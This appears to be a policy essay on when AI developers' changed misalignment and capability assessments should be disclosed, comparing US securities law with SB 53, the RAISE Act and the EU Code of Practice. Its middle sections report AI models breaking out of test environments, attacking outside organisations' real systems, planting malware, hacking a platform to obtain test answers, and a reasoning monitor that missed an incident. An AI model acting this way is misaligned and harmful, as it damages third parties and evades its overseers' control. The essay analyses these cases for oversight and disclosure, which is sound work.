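# When a changed misalignment assessment should have to be disclosed: what securities law offers and what it misses

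## Misalignment assessments and securities disclosure: the basics

A misalignment assessment is an AI developer's stated judgment, with reasons, of how likely misalignment in its models is to cause serious harm. A model is misaligned when its reasoning or behaviour departs from what its developer and users intend, in ways a well-informed person would object to. Developers revise these judgments as evidence comes in. Most people affected by a revision could not have made it themselves, because the evidence is inside the company.

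Since the 1930s, US securities law, the body of rules on what companies must tell investors, has dealt with cases where the facts change after a company makes a statement about its business. These cases raise the questions of whether the company must correct the statement, how soon, and who may sue if it doesn't. A changed misalignment assessment raises similar questions, so these rules are an obvious place to look for ways of handling one. But Congress wrote them to protect investors, and a misaligned model may do most of its harm to other people.

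### How a developer judges misalignment

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave a clear example of misalignment in the summer of 2026. It had run Claude through cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to break into practice targets. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that in four incidents the models gained unauthorised access to third parties' real systems. The company had already attributed the first three partly to a failure of operational security. It also named two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The configuration error was a human mistake, and the misalignment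 lies in what the models did once they were connected. Anthropic found one of the four incidents, which dated from January 2026, only in August because its first search had missed a batch of transcripts.

Anthropic's formal definition of misalignment applies to computations inside the model rather than to its behaviour. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in a review of the company's August 2026 assessment, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). A computation is misaligned if it influences the model's output, or plausibly could, and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (the document that sets out how Claude should behave). Scheming therefore counts even if it leaves no visible trace in an answer, but an honest mistake does not. A misalignment assessment is a different kind of statement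 from a cash balance because nobody can yet look inside a model and see whether it is misaligned. The developer has to infer this from partial evidence, and two careful people can disagree about the inference.

Before a model's release, the developer's staff test it for signs of dangerous goals and check whether it can recognise a test, hide its reasoning or underperform on purpose. After release, and during use inside the company, automated systems scan records of what the model did. The developer then writes an argument based on this evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) began its argument on sabotage with experience of earlier models, which gave some reason to expect no dangerous goals. It then cited the tests, which had found none, and the model's limited ability to fool those tests or carry out complex plans without visible reasoning. Next, it examined eight specific routes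 to disaster, such as a model planting weaknesses in code or poisoning its successors' training data, and considered the company's safeguards against each. It rated the risk "very low but not negligible".

The August version put the argument into a rough formula. As Mowshowitz sets it out, the total risk is a sum over kinds of misalignment:

$$\text{risk} = \sum_i p_i \times h_i \times u_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that misalignment of kind $i$ occurs, $h_i$ is the expected harm if it does, and $u_i$ is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to stop. The three kinds are misalignment the company already knows about, severe unknown misalignment across a broad range of situations, and severe unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Mowshowitz accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can calculate it. The contents pages of Anthropic's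 August *Risk Report* (2026) suggest why, since the claims that would supply the values use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely".

A rating built this way can change without any incident, because the company has become less sure of one term. Anthropic's rating went from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), but those labels don't show how large the change was.

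Misalignment assessments are easy to confuse with dangerous-capability assessments, in which developers judge whether a model can do things that call for extra safeguards, such as helping to make weapons or breaking into networks. A model might be very capable and quite well aligned, or the reverse. The February report had separate sections, each with its own rating: one on sabotage by the model itself, one on automated research and two on people using the model to make chemical or biological weapons. Capability is usually easier to establish than alignment, because a model that completes a dangerous task in a test has shown that it can, while one that behaves well may only have recognised the test.

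### Where the assessments appear

These judgments appear in three kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's policy on catastrophic risk, covering which dangers it will assess, what safeguards it plans and what it will publish. A system card accompanies one model and describes its tests and safeguards. In a risk report, the developer periodically assesses the catastrophic risk from all its models together, including some that it uses only internally, taking their safeguards into account.

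The risk report is the newest of these. It began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a practice run for obligations that Anthropic expected to face later. Bowman and colleagues avoided the term "safety case" because it would have implied that the company had reached a level of risk fixed in advance, and they wanted only to describe the level as they saw it. They knew of no comparable document from another leading developer. Such a document ages quickly. The pilot came out on October 28, 2025, but described risks as they stood that summer and focused on Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when drafting began.

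Under its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report has a coverage date, no more than 30 days before publication, up to which Anthropic claims the report is complete. Anthropic may include newer information but does not guarantee that this information is complete. The August report came out on August 14 with a coverage date of July 15. Between reports, Anthropic publishes analyses of single models in certain circumstances. In one from April 2026, on Claude Mythos Preview, it rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

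System cards can carry a rating too, so the same judgment may appear in more than one place. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had rated alignment risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body. As far as one can tell, the correction changed only the wording, not the underlying judgment. A disclosure rule triggered only by changes in wording would have applied to this correction, but it would not apply to a change in judgment that left the wording the same.

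Responsibility for the rating stays mostly within the company. Anthropic's experts draft the risk report, and the chief executive and a designated officer approve it before it goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body in the company's governance structure. The policy requires outside review only in limited cases, for instance when a report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research and also withholds information that an outside researcher would need. Some review happens even when it is not required. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its view of the August report's misalignment section on October 20, more than two months after the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version,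 and that the company could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. Anthropic made no redactions, but a review on these terms is not an audit in the accounting sense.

### How US securities disclosure works

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed two statutes that are still the basis of federal securities law. The Securities Act of 1933 covers the sale of new securities, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers trading afterwards. The 1934 act also created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces both. The SEC does not decide whether a share is a good investment, so a company may sell a very risky one if it describes the risks honestly enough for buyers to judge for themselves.

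The duties begin before the first public sale, when the company files a registration statement, and continue for as long as its shares trade. The main filings are these:

| Filing | When | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Registration statement (Form S-1 for most first offerings) | Before the company sells shares to the public | Business, finances, management, risk factors |
| Annual report (Form 10-K) | Once a year | Audited accounts, risk factors, management's discussion of results |
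| Quarterly report (Form 10-Q) | After each of the first three quarters | Unaudited accounts, important changes to the risk factors |
| Current report (Form 8-K) | Usually within four business days of a listed event | The event itself, such as a merger agreement or a change of auditor |

Mandatory quarterly reporting may not last. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, wrote that President Trump was moving to end it, and argued that event-driven reporting should be strengthened in exchange.

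A risk factor is a statement in a securities filing about something that could make the investment lose value. It resembles an entry in an AI risk report, but the two cover different harms. A risk report covers how likely the models are to contribute to a catastrophe, whoever suffers it, while risk factors cover what could hurt the company's shareholders. An incident that frightens customers away might therefore be a major item in the filing and a minor one in the risk report. The reverse could be true of a small rise in the chance of a distant disaster.

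The SEC can investigate a false or misleading statement, sue and seek civil penalties, and the Justice Department can prosecute wilful violations. Investors can also sue, often as a class. If a registration statement contained an important falsehood or omission when it took effect, people who bought shares issued under it can sue under section 11 of the 1933 act without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the offering) can defend themselves by showing that they took reasonable care, but the company cannot use this defence.

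Investors usually challenge later statements under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against fraud. These claims are harder to win because the investor must show intent or recklessness, as well as a loss that the deception caused. But the rule also covers statements outside formal filings. A press release can support a claim if investors would rely on it, and a system card or risk report plausibly can too. A person who never bought or sold the shares cannot bring a private suit under the rule, even if the model harmed that person directly.

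### Why the question is now practical

Until late 2026, all this had little to do with Anthropic. Strauss and O'Reilly complained in October 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI could raise vast sums privately while disclosing less than listed companies did. A year later, Anthropic had filed its registration statement with the SEC, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq under the ticker ANT on November 19, 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the shares closed that day just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026) calls it the first company devoted solely to AI to go public.

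The company therefore now describes the same risk to two audiences. It tells the public in risk reports and system cards how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe, and tells investors in its registration statement and later filings what could damage the business. Under its policy, the next risk report is due by mid-February 2027. If the rating changes again, the company's lawyers will have to consider whether the filings need to change too.

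Not everyone thinks misalignment belongs in securities filings. Strauss and O'Reilly want much more disclosure from AI companies, including a new Form 8-K item for AI incidents, but they would leave out runaway superintelligence and concentrate on risks that come from competition for markets. That distinction looks harder to draw after 2026, because when a company's product breaks into strangers' computers during a test, the event is both evidence about misalignment and a commercial problem, with victims to notify and customers to reassure. Their list of reportable incidents also includes systemic model failures and major changes to safety guardrails, which would cover some cases of misalignment.

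A disclosure rule has to specify how large a change in an assessment must be before the developer has to publish it. Securities law uses a test of importance called materiality, which depends on what a reasonable investor would want to know. The test is awkward to apply when an assessment moves between two adjacent phrases on a verbal scale, and the reasonable investor may be the wrong standard for a risk that falls mainly on others.

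Three to six months between risk reports is a long time in AI development, but the four business days allowed for a current report may be too short for a judgment that several teams are still arguing over. A deadline also needs a trigger, the event or judgment from which it runs. Unlike the signing of a merger agreement, a growing suspicion that a model is less well aligned than the last report stated may have no specific date.

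Another question is whether a developer should be liable for leaving an old assessment in place. A rating of "very low" can be honest when it is published and misleading two months later, if it remains unchanged on the company's website. Investors have sued over risk factors that described something as a possibility when it had already happened, and an outdated rating looks like a similar problem. But the rating is also an opinion based on incomplete evidence, and Anthropic publishes its ratings voluntarily. A developer that faces a lawsuit over every opinion it is slow to revise may publish fewer of them.

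## How misalignment and capability assessments changed in 2025 and 2026

Between October 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic published four ratings of the risk that its models might, acting on their own, help cause a catastrophe. The first three included the words "very low", and the fourth was "low". In the same period, the company became less confident in a finding but still maintained it, disclosed that an important safeguard had not been running for some users, and withdrew its first explanation of a serious incident. A disclosure rule would have to deal with all of these, some of which are much harder to date than others.

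### The rise from "very low" to "low"

In the pilot report of October 2025, Bowman and colleagues put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic used nearly the same words as the pilot report in February 2026, and in March METR (2026) accepted them, with reservations, for Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic was concerned that a model with wide access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, and so make a later global catastrophe much more likely, for instance by half or more.

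Anthropic's next *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to a small set of customers. Anthropic considered it the best-aligned model it had released, yet rated the overall risk higher than for earlier models, mainly because it was more capable. Staff were letting the model work with less supervision, and its skill in software and cybersecurity made it better at getting around restrictions. Anthropic also relied less on its experience with earlier models, because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between previous releases. It also reported errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, which it thought acceptable at this level of capability but not for stronger models. These concerns changed the rating only from "very low but not negligible" to "very low, but higher than for previous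 models", so a reader who compared just the first two words would have missed the change.

For the August rating, Anthropic organised the argument into eight claims. One is that severe misalignment of an unknown kind, present across a broad range of situations, is "very unlikely". Four pieces of evidence support it: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and the alignment tests. Anthropic thinks two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it only "somewhat unlikely". Together the four can justify a stronger conclusion than any one alone, but only if they don't share a weakness. If the models can tell when someone is testing them, for example, the alignment tests are weaker evidence, and so is the good record of earlier models that passed similar tests. Anthropic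 lists this among the limitations of its argument. It also considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if this kind of misalignment exists.

Anthropic raised the rating because of the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to both Axios and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The incidents were nowhere near catastrophic, and the most likely explanation for their effect on a catastrophic risk rating is that they made Anthropic more uncertain. In September, Anthropic conceded that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Most of the eight claims depend in some way on tests that Anthropic had learned could miss things, although it had not found a model with dangerous long-term goals.

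The timing is a problem for any rule that relies on coverage dates. Anthropic began looking for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed a similar one on July 21, six days after the August report's coverage date, so the evidence that changed the rating was newer than that date. Anthropic's policy allows this, but it means the 30 days between the coverage date and publication on August 14 are a poor measure of how quickly the company reported the change. Anthropic published the report between 15 and 24 days after it discovered the incidents.

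Anthropic had also changed what it was rating. In February the threat included "more innocent mistakes" that a model might make when the stakes were high, but from April the company left honest mistakes out. A higher rating for a narrower category suggests that the real increase was larger than the labels imply. But the April update also widened the category, from catastrophic outcomes to "significantly harmful" ones, so the ratings are roughly comparable at best.

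### The cybersecurity incidents, judged twice

The models in the OpenAI incident of July 21 had broken out of an isolated test environment. They then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the solutions to their test, as the software developer Willison (2026) recounts. Anthropic then searched its own records and published its findings on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found three incidents, across six of 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models gained access to the systems of outside organisations. The earliest dated from April.

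On July 30, Anthropic viewed these incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. In their written reasoning, the models regularly called the internet a simulation, as their instructions had led them to expect, so they seemed to have attacked real targets by mistake.

Five days later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also disclosed an incident. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and disabled some safety filters. According to the main figures Willison quotes from the technical paper, AISI found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges between July 25 and 28. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm. Claude Mythos 5, which had taken part in the incidents at Anthropic, was also involved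 in this one. This made a faulty configuration look less convincing as the main explanation, because AISI had connected the model on purpose.

By August 31 Anthropic no longer believed that the incidents were "operational issues alone". It had paused outside cybersecurity testing of unreleased models, and it named the two model faults that it would analyse in full on September 9. It was most worried about Mythos 5, which had placed malicious software in a public repository, where 15 outside systems installed it, and had then entered a security company's database.

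For the September assessment, Anthropic combined four methods. Researchers read each model's written reasoning alongside its actions. They paused the record of an incident at chosen points and asked the model about its situation. They edited the record, for instance by adding signs that a target was real, and re-ran the model from there to see whether it would act differently. They also used interpretability tools, which turn a model's internal activity into words or scores, to check whether that activity differed from what the model wrote.

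The evidence against the July explanation is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. So it could interpret the evidence correctly, but mostly failed to do so while pursuing the task.

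The re-runs suggest that Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation had little to do with what it did. When researchers added signs at one point in the record that the environment was real, the share of re-runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it kept acting outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. When researchers told it unambiguously that it was dealing with a live system, it never continued by the original route, though in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before the action, but only 40% when given three turns earlier.

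The two other models that Anthropic studied in depth behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. It was much less likely to proceed when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was not, and stopped when it discovered its mistake. But it carried on in most re-runs, so it may have stopped the first time only by luck.

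None of this proves that a model knowingly lied, and the interpretability results are only weak evidence of it. Anthropic relied heavily on other AI models to classify the outputs, so it trusts the comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned task, coordinated with each other or tried to hide what they had done. It described the behaviour as a more severe form of faults it had already reported in system cards. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models took these actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which it was, so it is hard to know how they would behave against a real target.

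Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents, which bears directly on the safeguards in the misalignment rating. The new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a set of monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's staff had made much the same mistake in July. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said, and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis.

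Anthropic published its first account within nine days of OpenAI's disclosure and the full correction 41 days later. The first account was still useful, because its description of what the models did has largely held up and other developers could start checking their own records. Its explanation was weaker, because it needed experiments that nobody could have finished in nine days.

Anthropic found the fourth incident, which the July search had missed, while assembling records for METR's independent investigation. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else of similar severity. The fourth incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so Anthropic's records already contained evidence relevant to the rating when it published its February report, which focused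 on Opus 4.6, but it seems nobody had looked. Anthropic has studied this incident only briefly and doesn't consider it worse than the others, so the February rating might have been the same anyway.

### Automated research: less confidence in the same finding

Anthropic also rates the risk that automated research and development will speed up technical progress faster than people can manage. In February it rated this risk "very low" because it considered Opus 4.6 far from able to fully automate the work involved. It was already looking for new ways to measure this ability as its existing tests became saturated, meaning that models did so well on them that the scores no longer showed how much better one model was than another.

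METR (2026) reviewed that part of the February report on May 8. In the updated review, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it had several significant objections to the rigour of the analysis. This is a criticism of the argument and doesn't by itself mean that the risk was higher. METR published its original review alongside the updated one, which allowed for changes that it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Apparently, a published assessment can change through edits to an existing risk report before the next one is released.

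Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic's rating for automated research was "low" and its tests were saturating. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products and systems. Anthropic still found that it had not reached its threshold for concern, which SiliconANGLE quotes as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", but it was less confident about this than before. It had also revised the threshold since the previous report, which makes it harder to tell how much of the change in its assessment came from changed facts.

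The public version of the August report gave an incomplete picture of these doubts. Anthropic wrote there that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version, which METR had read, was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate slightly below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence matched the central estimate, but someone who read only that sentence could not have known how close the estimate was to the threshold, or that Anthropic thought it might already have passed it.

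METR gave its own view on November 5 in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but disagreed about the early-warning threshold, which METR thought those models had plausibly crossed. A disclosure rule based only on overall risk ratings would not capture this disagreement.

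As Brinsa summarises METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is very rough, and the team would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. One input was a composite of many test scores, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also attributed only about 80% of the increase to AI. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, so whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold of two could depend on whether speedups with other causes count.

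The terms on which METR worked affect how much outsiders can learn from its reviews. Jurkovic and colleagues described their October 20 review of the misalignment section, which Anthropic left unredacted, as relatively lightweight. Anthropic's comments on it led to minor edits but changed no conclusions. For the November reviews, METR saw much more, including test scores of unreleased models and internal training data, and spoke to Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions make the November reviews harder for outsiders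 to check than the October one, even though METR had more information for them.

### Contractor conversations without weapons filters

Some assessments change because a developer discovers a problem with its safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers, automated filters that block a conversation if a model seems to be helping someone make biological weapons. It first released models with these filters in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the filters did not run on the 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in the August report. The Next Web considers it the most serious item in the report, though most press coverage was about the misalignment rating.

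The gap concerns misuse by people, so it belongs to the company's dangerous-capability assessments and not to its misalignment assessment. In February, Anthropic had rated the risk of models helping to make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and had listed the real-time filters among the protections. When it raised the misalignment rating in August, it updated its view of the present and left the old rating as a record of what it had believed. The filter gap concerns a period that was already over, and means one of the facts behind the February weapons rating was wrong from the start. A missing filter is also much easier to establish than a misaligned model, because the filters either ran on a conversation or didn't.

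The February rating depended partly on protections that were not fully in place, and readers could not find this out until August. The gap doesn't show that any contractor tried to make a weapon, and contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the general public.

### OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating

OpenAI has rated the cybersecurity capabilities of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical". The rating was public by December 1, 2026, when AISI published test results that it considers consistent with the rating. With safeguards off, both models took over AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never done so. A setup error had given both Astra models some extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network.

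It is hard to date when a model crosses a capability threshold, even though passing a test seems more clear-cut than a change in a misalignment rating. The model may have had the capability for weeks before anyone tested it, and the developer still has to decide whether success in a simulation is enough to cross the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is even harder to date because it depends on an estimated rate of progress, so no single test can show that a model has crossed it.

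### Dates and lags

The table shows what is known about the timing of each change. Where a source gives only a month, the table gives the lag as a range.

| Change | Date of the evidence | Date of the judgment or discovery | Publication | Lag to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot misalignment rating, "very low" | Mostly up to August 20, 2025 | Unknown | October 28, 2025 | 69 days |
| Misalignment rating raised to "low" | Coverage date July 15, 2026; incidents found July 21–30 | Unknown | August 14, 2026 | 30 days from the coverage date; 15–24 from finding the incidents |
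| Less confidence about automated research | Coverage date July 15, 2026 | Unknown | August 14, 2026 | 30 days |
| Contractor filter gap | May 2025 to April 2026 | Unknown | August 14, 2026 | 106–135 days from the end of the gap |
| First three incidents at Anthropic | April 2026 onwards | Found July 21–30, 2026 | July 30, 2026 | At most 9 days from discovery |
| Incidents at AISI | July 25–28, 2026 | Unknown | August 4, 2026 | 7 days from the last test |
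| Incidents reclassified as misalignment | First account July 30, 2026 | Unknown, but no later than August 31 | August 31 in brief, September 9 in full | 32 and 41 days |
| Fourth incident at Anthropic | January 2026 | Found in August 2026 | September 9, 2026 | 9–39 days from discovery; at least 221 from the event |
| METR's disagreement about the research threshold | Models of July 15, 2026 | Unknown | November 5, 2026 | 113 days |
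| OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating | Unknown | Unknown | By December 1, 2026 | Unknown |

The evidence dates in the first row come from Anthropic, which finished the main draft of the pilot on August 20, 2025 and then revised it in response to reviewers. Between the pilot and the August 2026 report, the lag fell from 69 days to 30, the longest the company's policy now allows.

The column for the internal judgment matters most for a deadline, and it is mostly empty. Anthropic decided to raise the misalignment rating at some point between late July and August 14, but the published documents don't show whether its experts agreed on this in a day or argued about it for two weeks. It is also unclear when Anthropic learned about the missing filters. If it turned them on in April because someone had noticed the gap, it knew for more than three months before it told the public. If it turned them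 on for another reason and recognised the problem only while preparing the August report, the delay was much shorter.

The reclassified incidents are an especially difficult case. Anthropic cited them on August 14 as a reason to raise its misalignment rating, although its public position was still that they were closer to operational failures. It may have already begun to doubt that explanation, or it may have raised the rating because the incidents exposed weak containment, which increases the risk from misalignment even if the company's view of the models stays the same. The disclosure period for the new judgment could therefore have started before August 14, on August 31, or when the experiments were finished in September, depending on how certain the company had to be.

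It isn't obvious that Anthropic's judgment about automated research changed after August. METR's conclusion in November was partly a disagreement with that judgment, and a developer that keeps its opinion after reading a critical review has no new assessment to disclose. But Anthropic had already judged by August 14 that the speedup might exceed a factor of two. That view was in the private August report, and the public learned of it from METR in November.

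When Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in August, its staff were already using the model heavily, and Axios reported that the company had no plans to release it. A system card normally comes out with a release, so an unreleased model may never have one. The public might then not learn that an assessment of the model has changed until the next risk report, even if the people working with it noticed the change months earlier.

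## What AI laws and company policies already require when an assessment changes

A developer may have to disclose information when it releases a new model, when an incident happens, or when it changes its judgment about a model it has already assessed. Most existing rules cover only the first two cases. A European code of practice has the clearest rule on changed judgments. Under it, the developer sends its revised assessment to a regulator, and the public may see a summary or nothing. California and New York laws indirectly cover some changed judgments. Anthropic's policy allows the company to wait up to about seven months before publishing a changed judgment.

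### The main rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts most of its duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. It mainly addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, such as a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Lost share value does not count as property damage, so SB 53 leaves out the loss that securities law is most concerned with.

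According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage these risks. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty clause names only large developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements.

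New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), lawyers at the firm Cooley, write in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that the act, as amended, largely follows California's law but gives developers less time to report incidents. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said the maximum penalties were $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

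The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk". The act describes these duties only briefly, and the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Companies sign the Code voluntarily and can then use it to show that they comply with the act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, but Meta refused. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these models, and the act gave the Commission the power to fine their developers from August 2026. Fines would be for breaching the act, since the Code is not law.

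| Rule | What starts the duty | Deadline | Who sees the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, safety framework | A material change to the framework | 30 days | The public, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53, transparency report | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | By deployment | The public, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53, internal-use summary | The calendar | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
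| SB 53, critical safety incident | Discovery of the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The same office, or another suitable authority in urgent cases | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, framework and transparency report | As in California | 30 days; by deployment | The public | $1 million, then $3 million |
| RAISE Act, risk summary | The calendar | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | State officials | $1 million, then $3 million |
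| RAISE Act, critical safety incident | The incident | 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger | State officials | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Code, updated model report | Reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds | A reasonable time to finish, then five business days | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
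| EU Code, serious incident | Awareness that the model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | As above |
| Anthropic's policy, risk report | The calendar | Every three to six months | The public, with redactions | None |
| Anthropic's policy, extra analysis | A finding that an internal model is significantly riskier than those already analysed | 30 days | The public | None |

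### Rules that start with a new model

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. The report, which can be a system card, summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The same duty applies when the developer deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model, and its framework must explain how it decides what counts as one.

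Reassessing a model doesn't modify it, so SB 53 did not require a new transparency report when Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had behaved worse in the cybersecurity incidents than the company first thought.

The 30-day rule for frameworks has a similar limit. Suppose a developer's framework sets a threshold for automated research at a doubling of the pace of progress. Redefining the threshold would probably be a material modification, so the developer would have to publish the new text with a justification. If the developer keeps the threshold but comes to believe that its models have crossed it, the framework hasn't changed and the rule doesn't apply. The second event seems more important for the public to know about.

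### Rules that start with an incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, either because someone tampered with or stole the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or because the developer lost control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth, the only one that requires no harm, is when the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

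These definitions probably left out the four incidents that Anthropic found in its records. The models gained access to strangers' systems, but there is no report that anyone was hurt, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they did. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face might qualify if the agents used deception to get past OpenAI's monitoring, but the state would also have to show that the attack demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. So events serious enough to change a misalignment rating can fall outside the incident rule.

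The EU Code would be more likely to cover them. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. Deadlines for other harms range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to health or property. Anthropic took up to nine days to publish its first three incidents after finding them, so a developer that had to report under the Code might need to tell regulators before it was ready to tell the public.

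Under California's SB 53, a developer that learns more after its first report "may file an amended report", but doesn't have to. The Code requires it to analyse the root cause, update regulators at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and then submit a final report within 60 days. When a developer changes its explanation, as Anthropic did for the summer incidents, it could naturally include the new one in the Code's follow-up reports, but SB 53 would allow it to leave the old one on file.

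New York's 72-hour deadline will probably make such corrections more common, since even nine days were too few for Anthropic to get the explanation right. The shorter deadline therefore makes a duty to correct the first report more necessary.

### When only the judgment has changed

Under the EU Code, a developer's model report must explain why the developer considers the model's systemic risks acceptable and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined.

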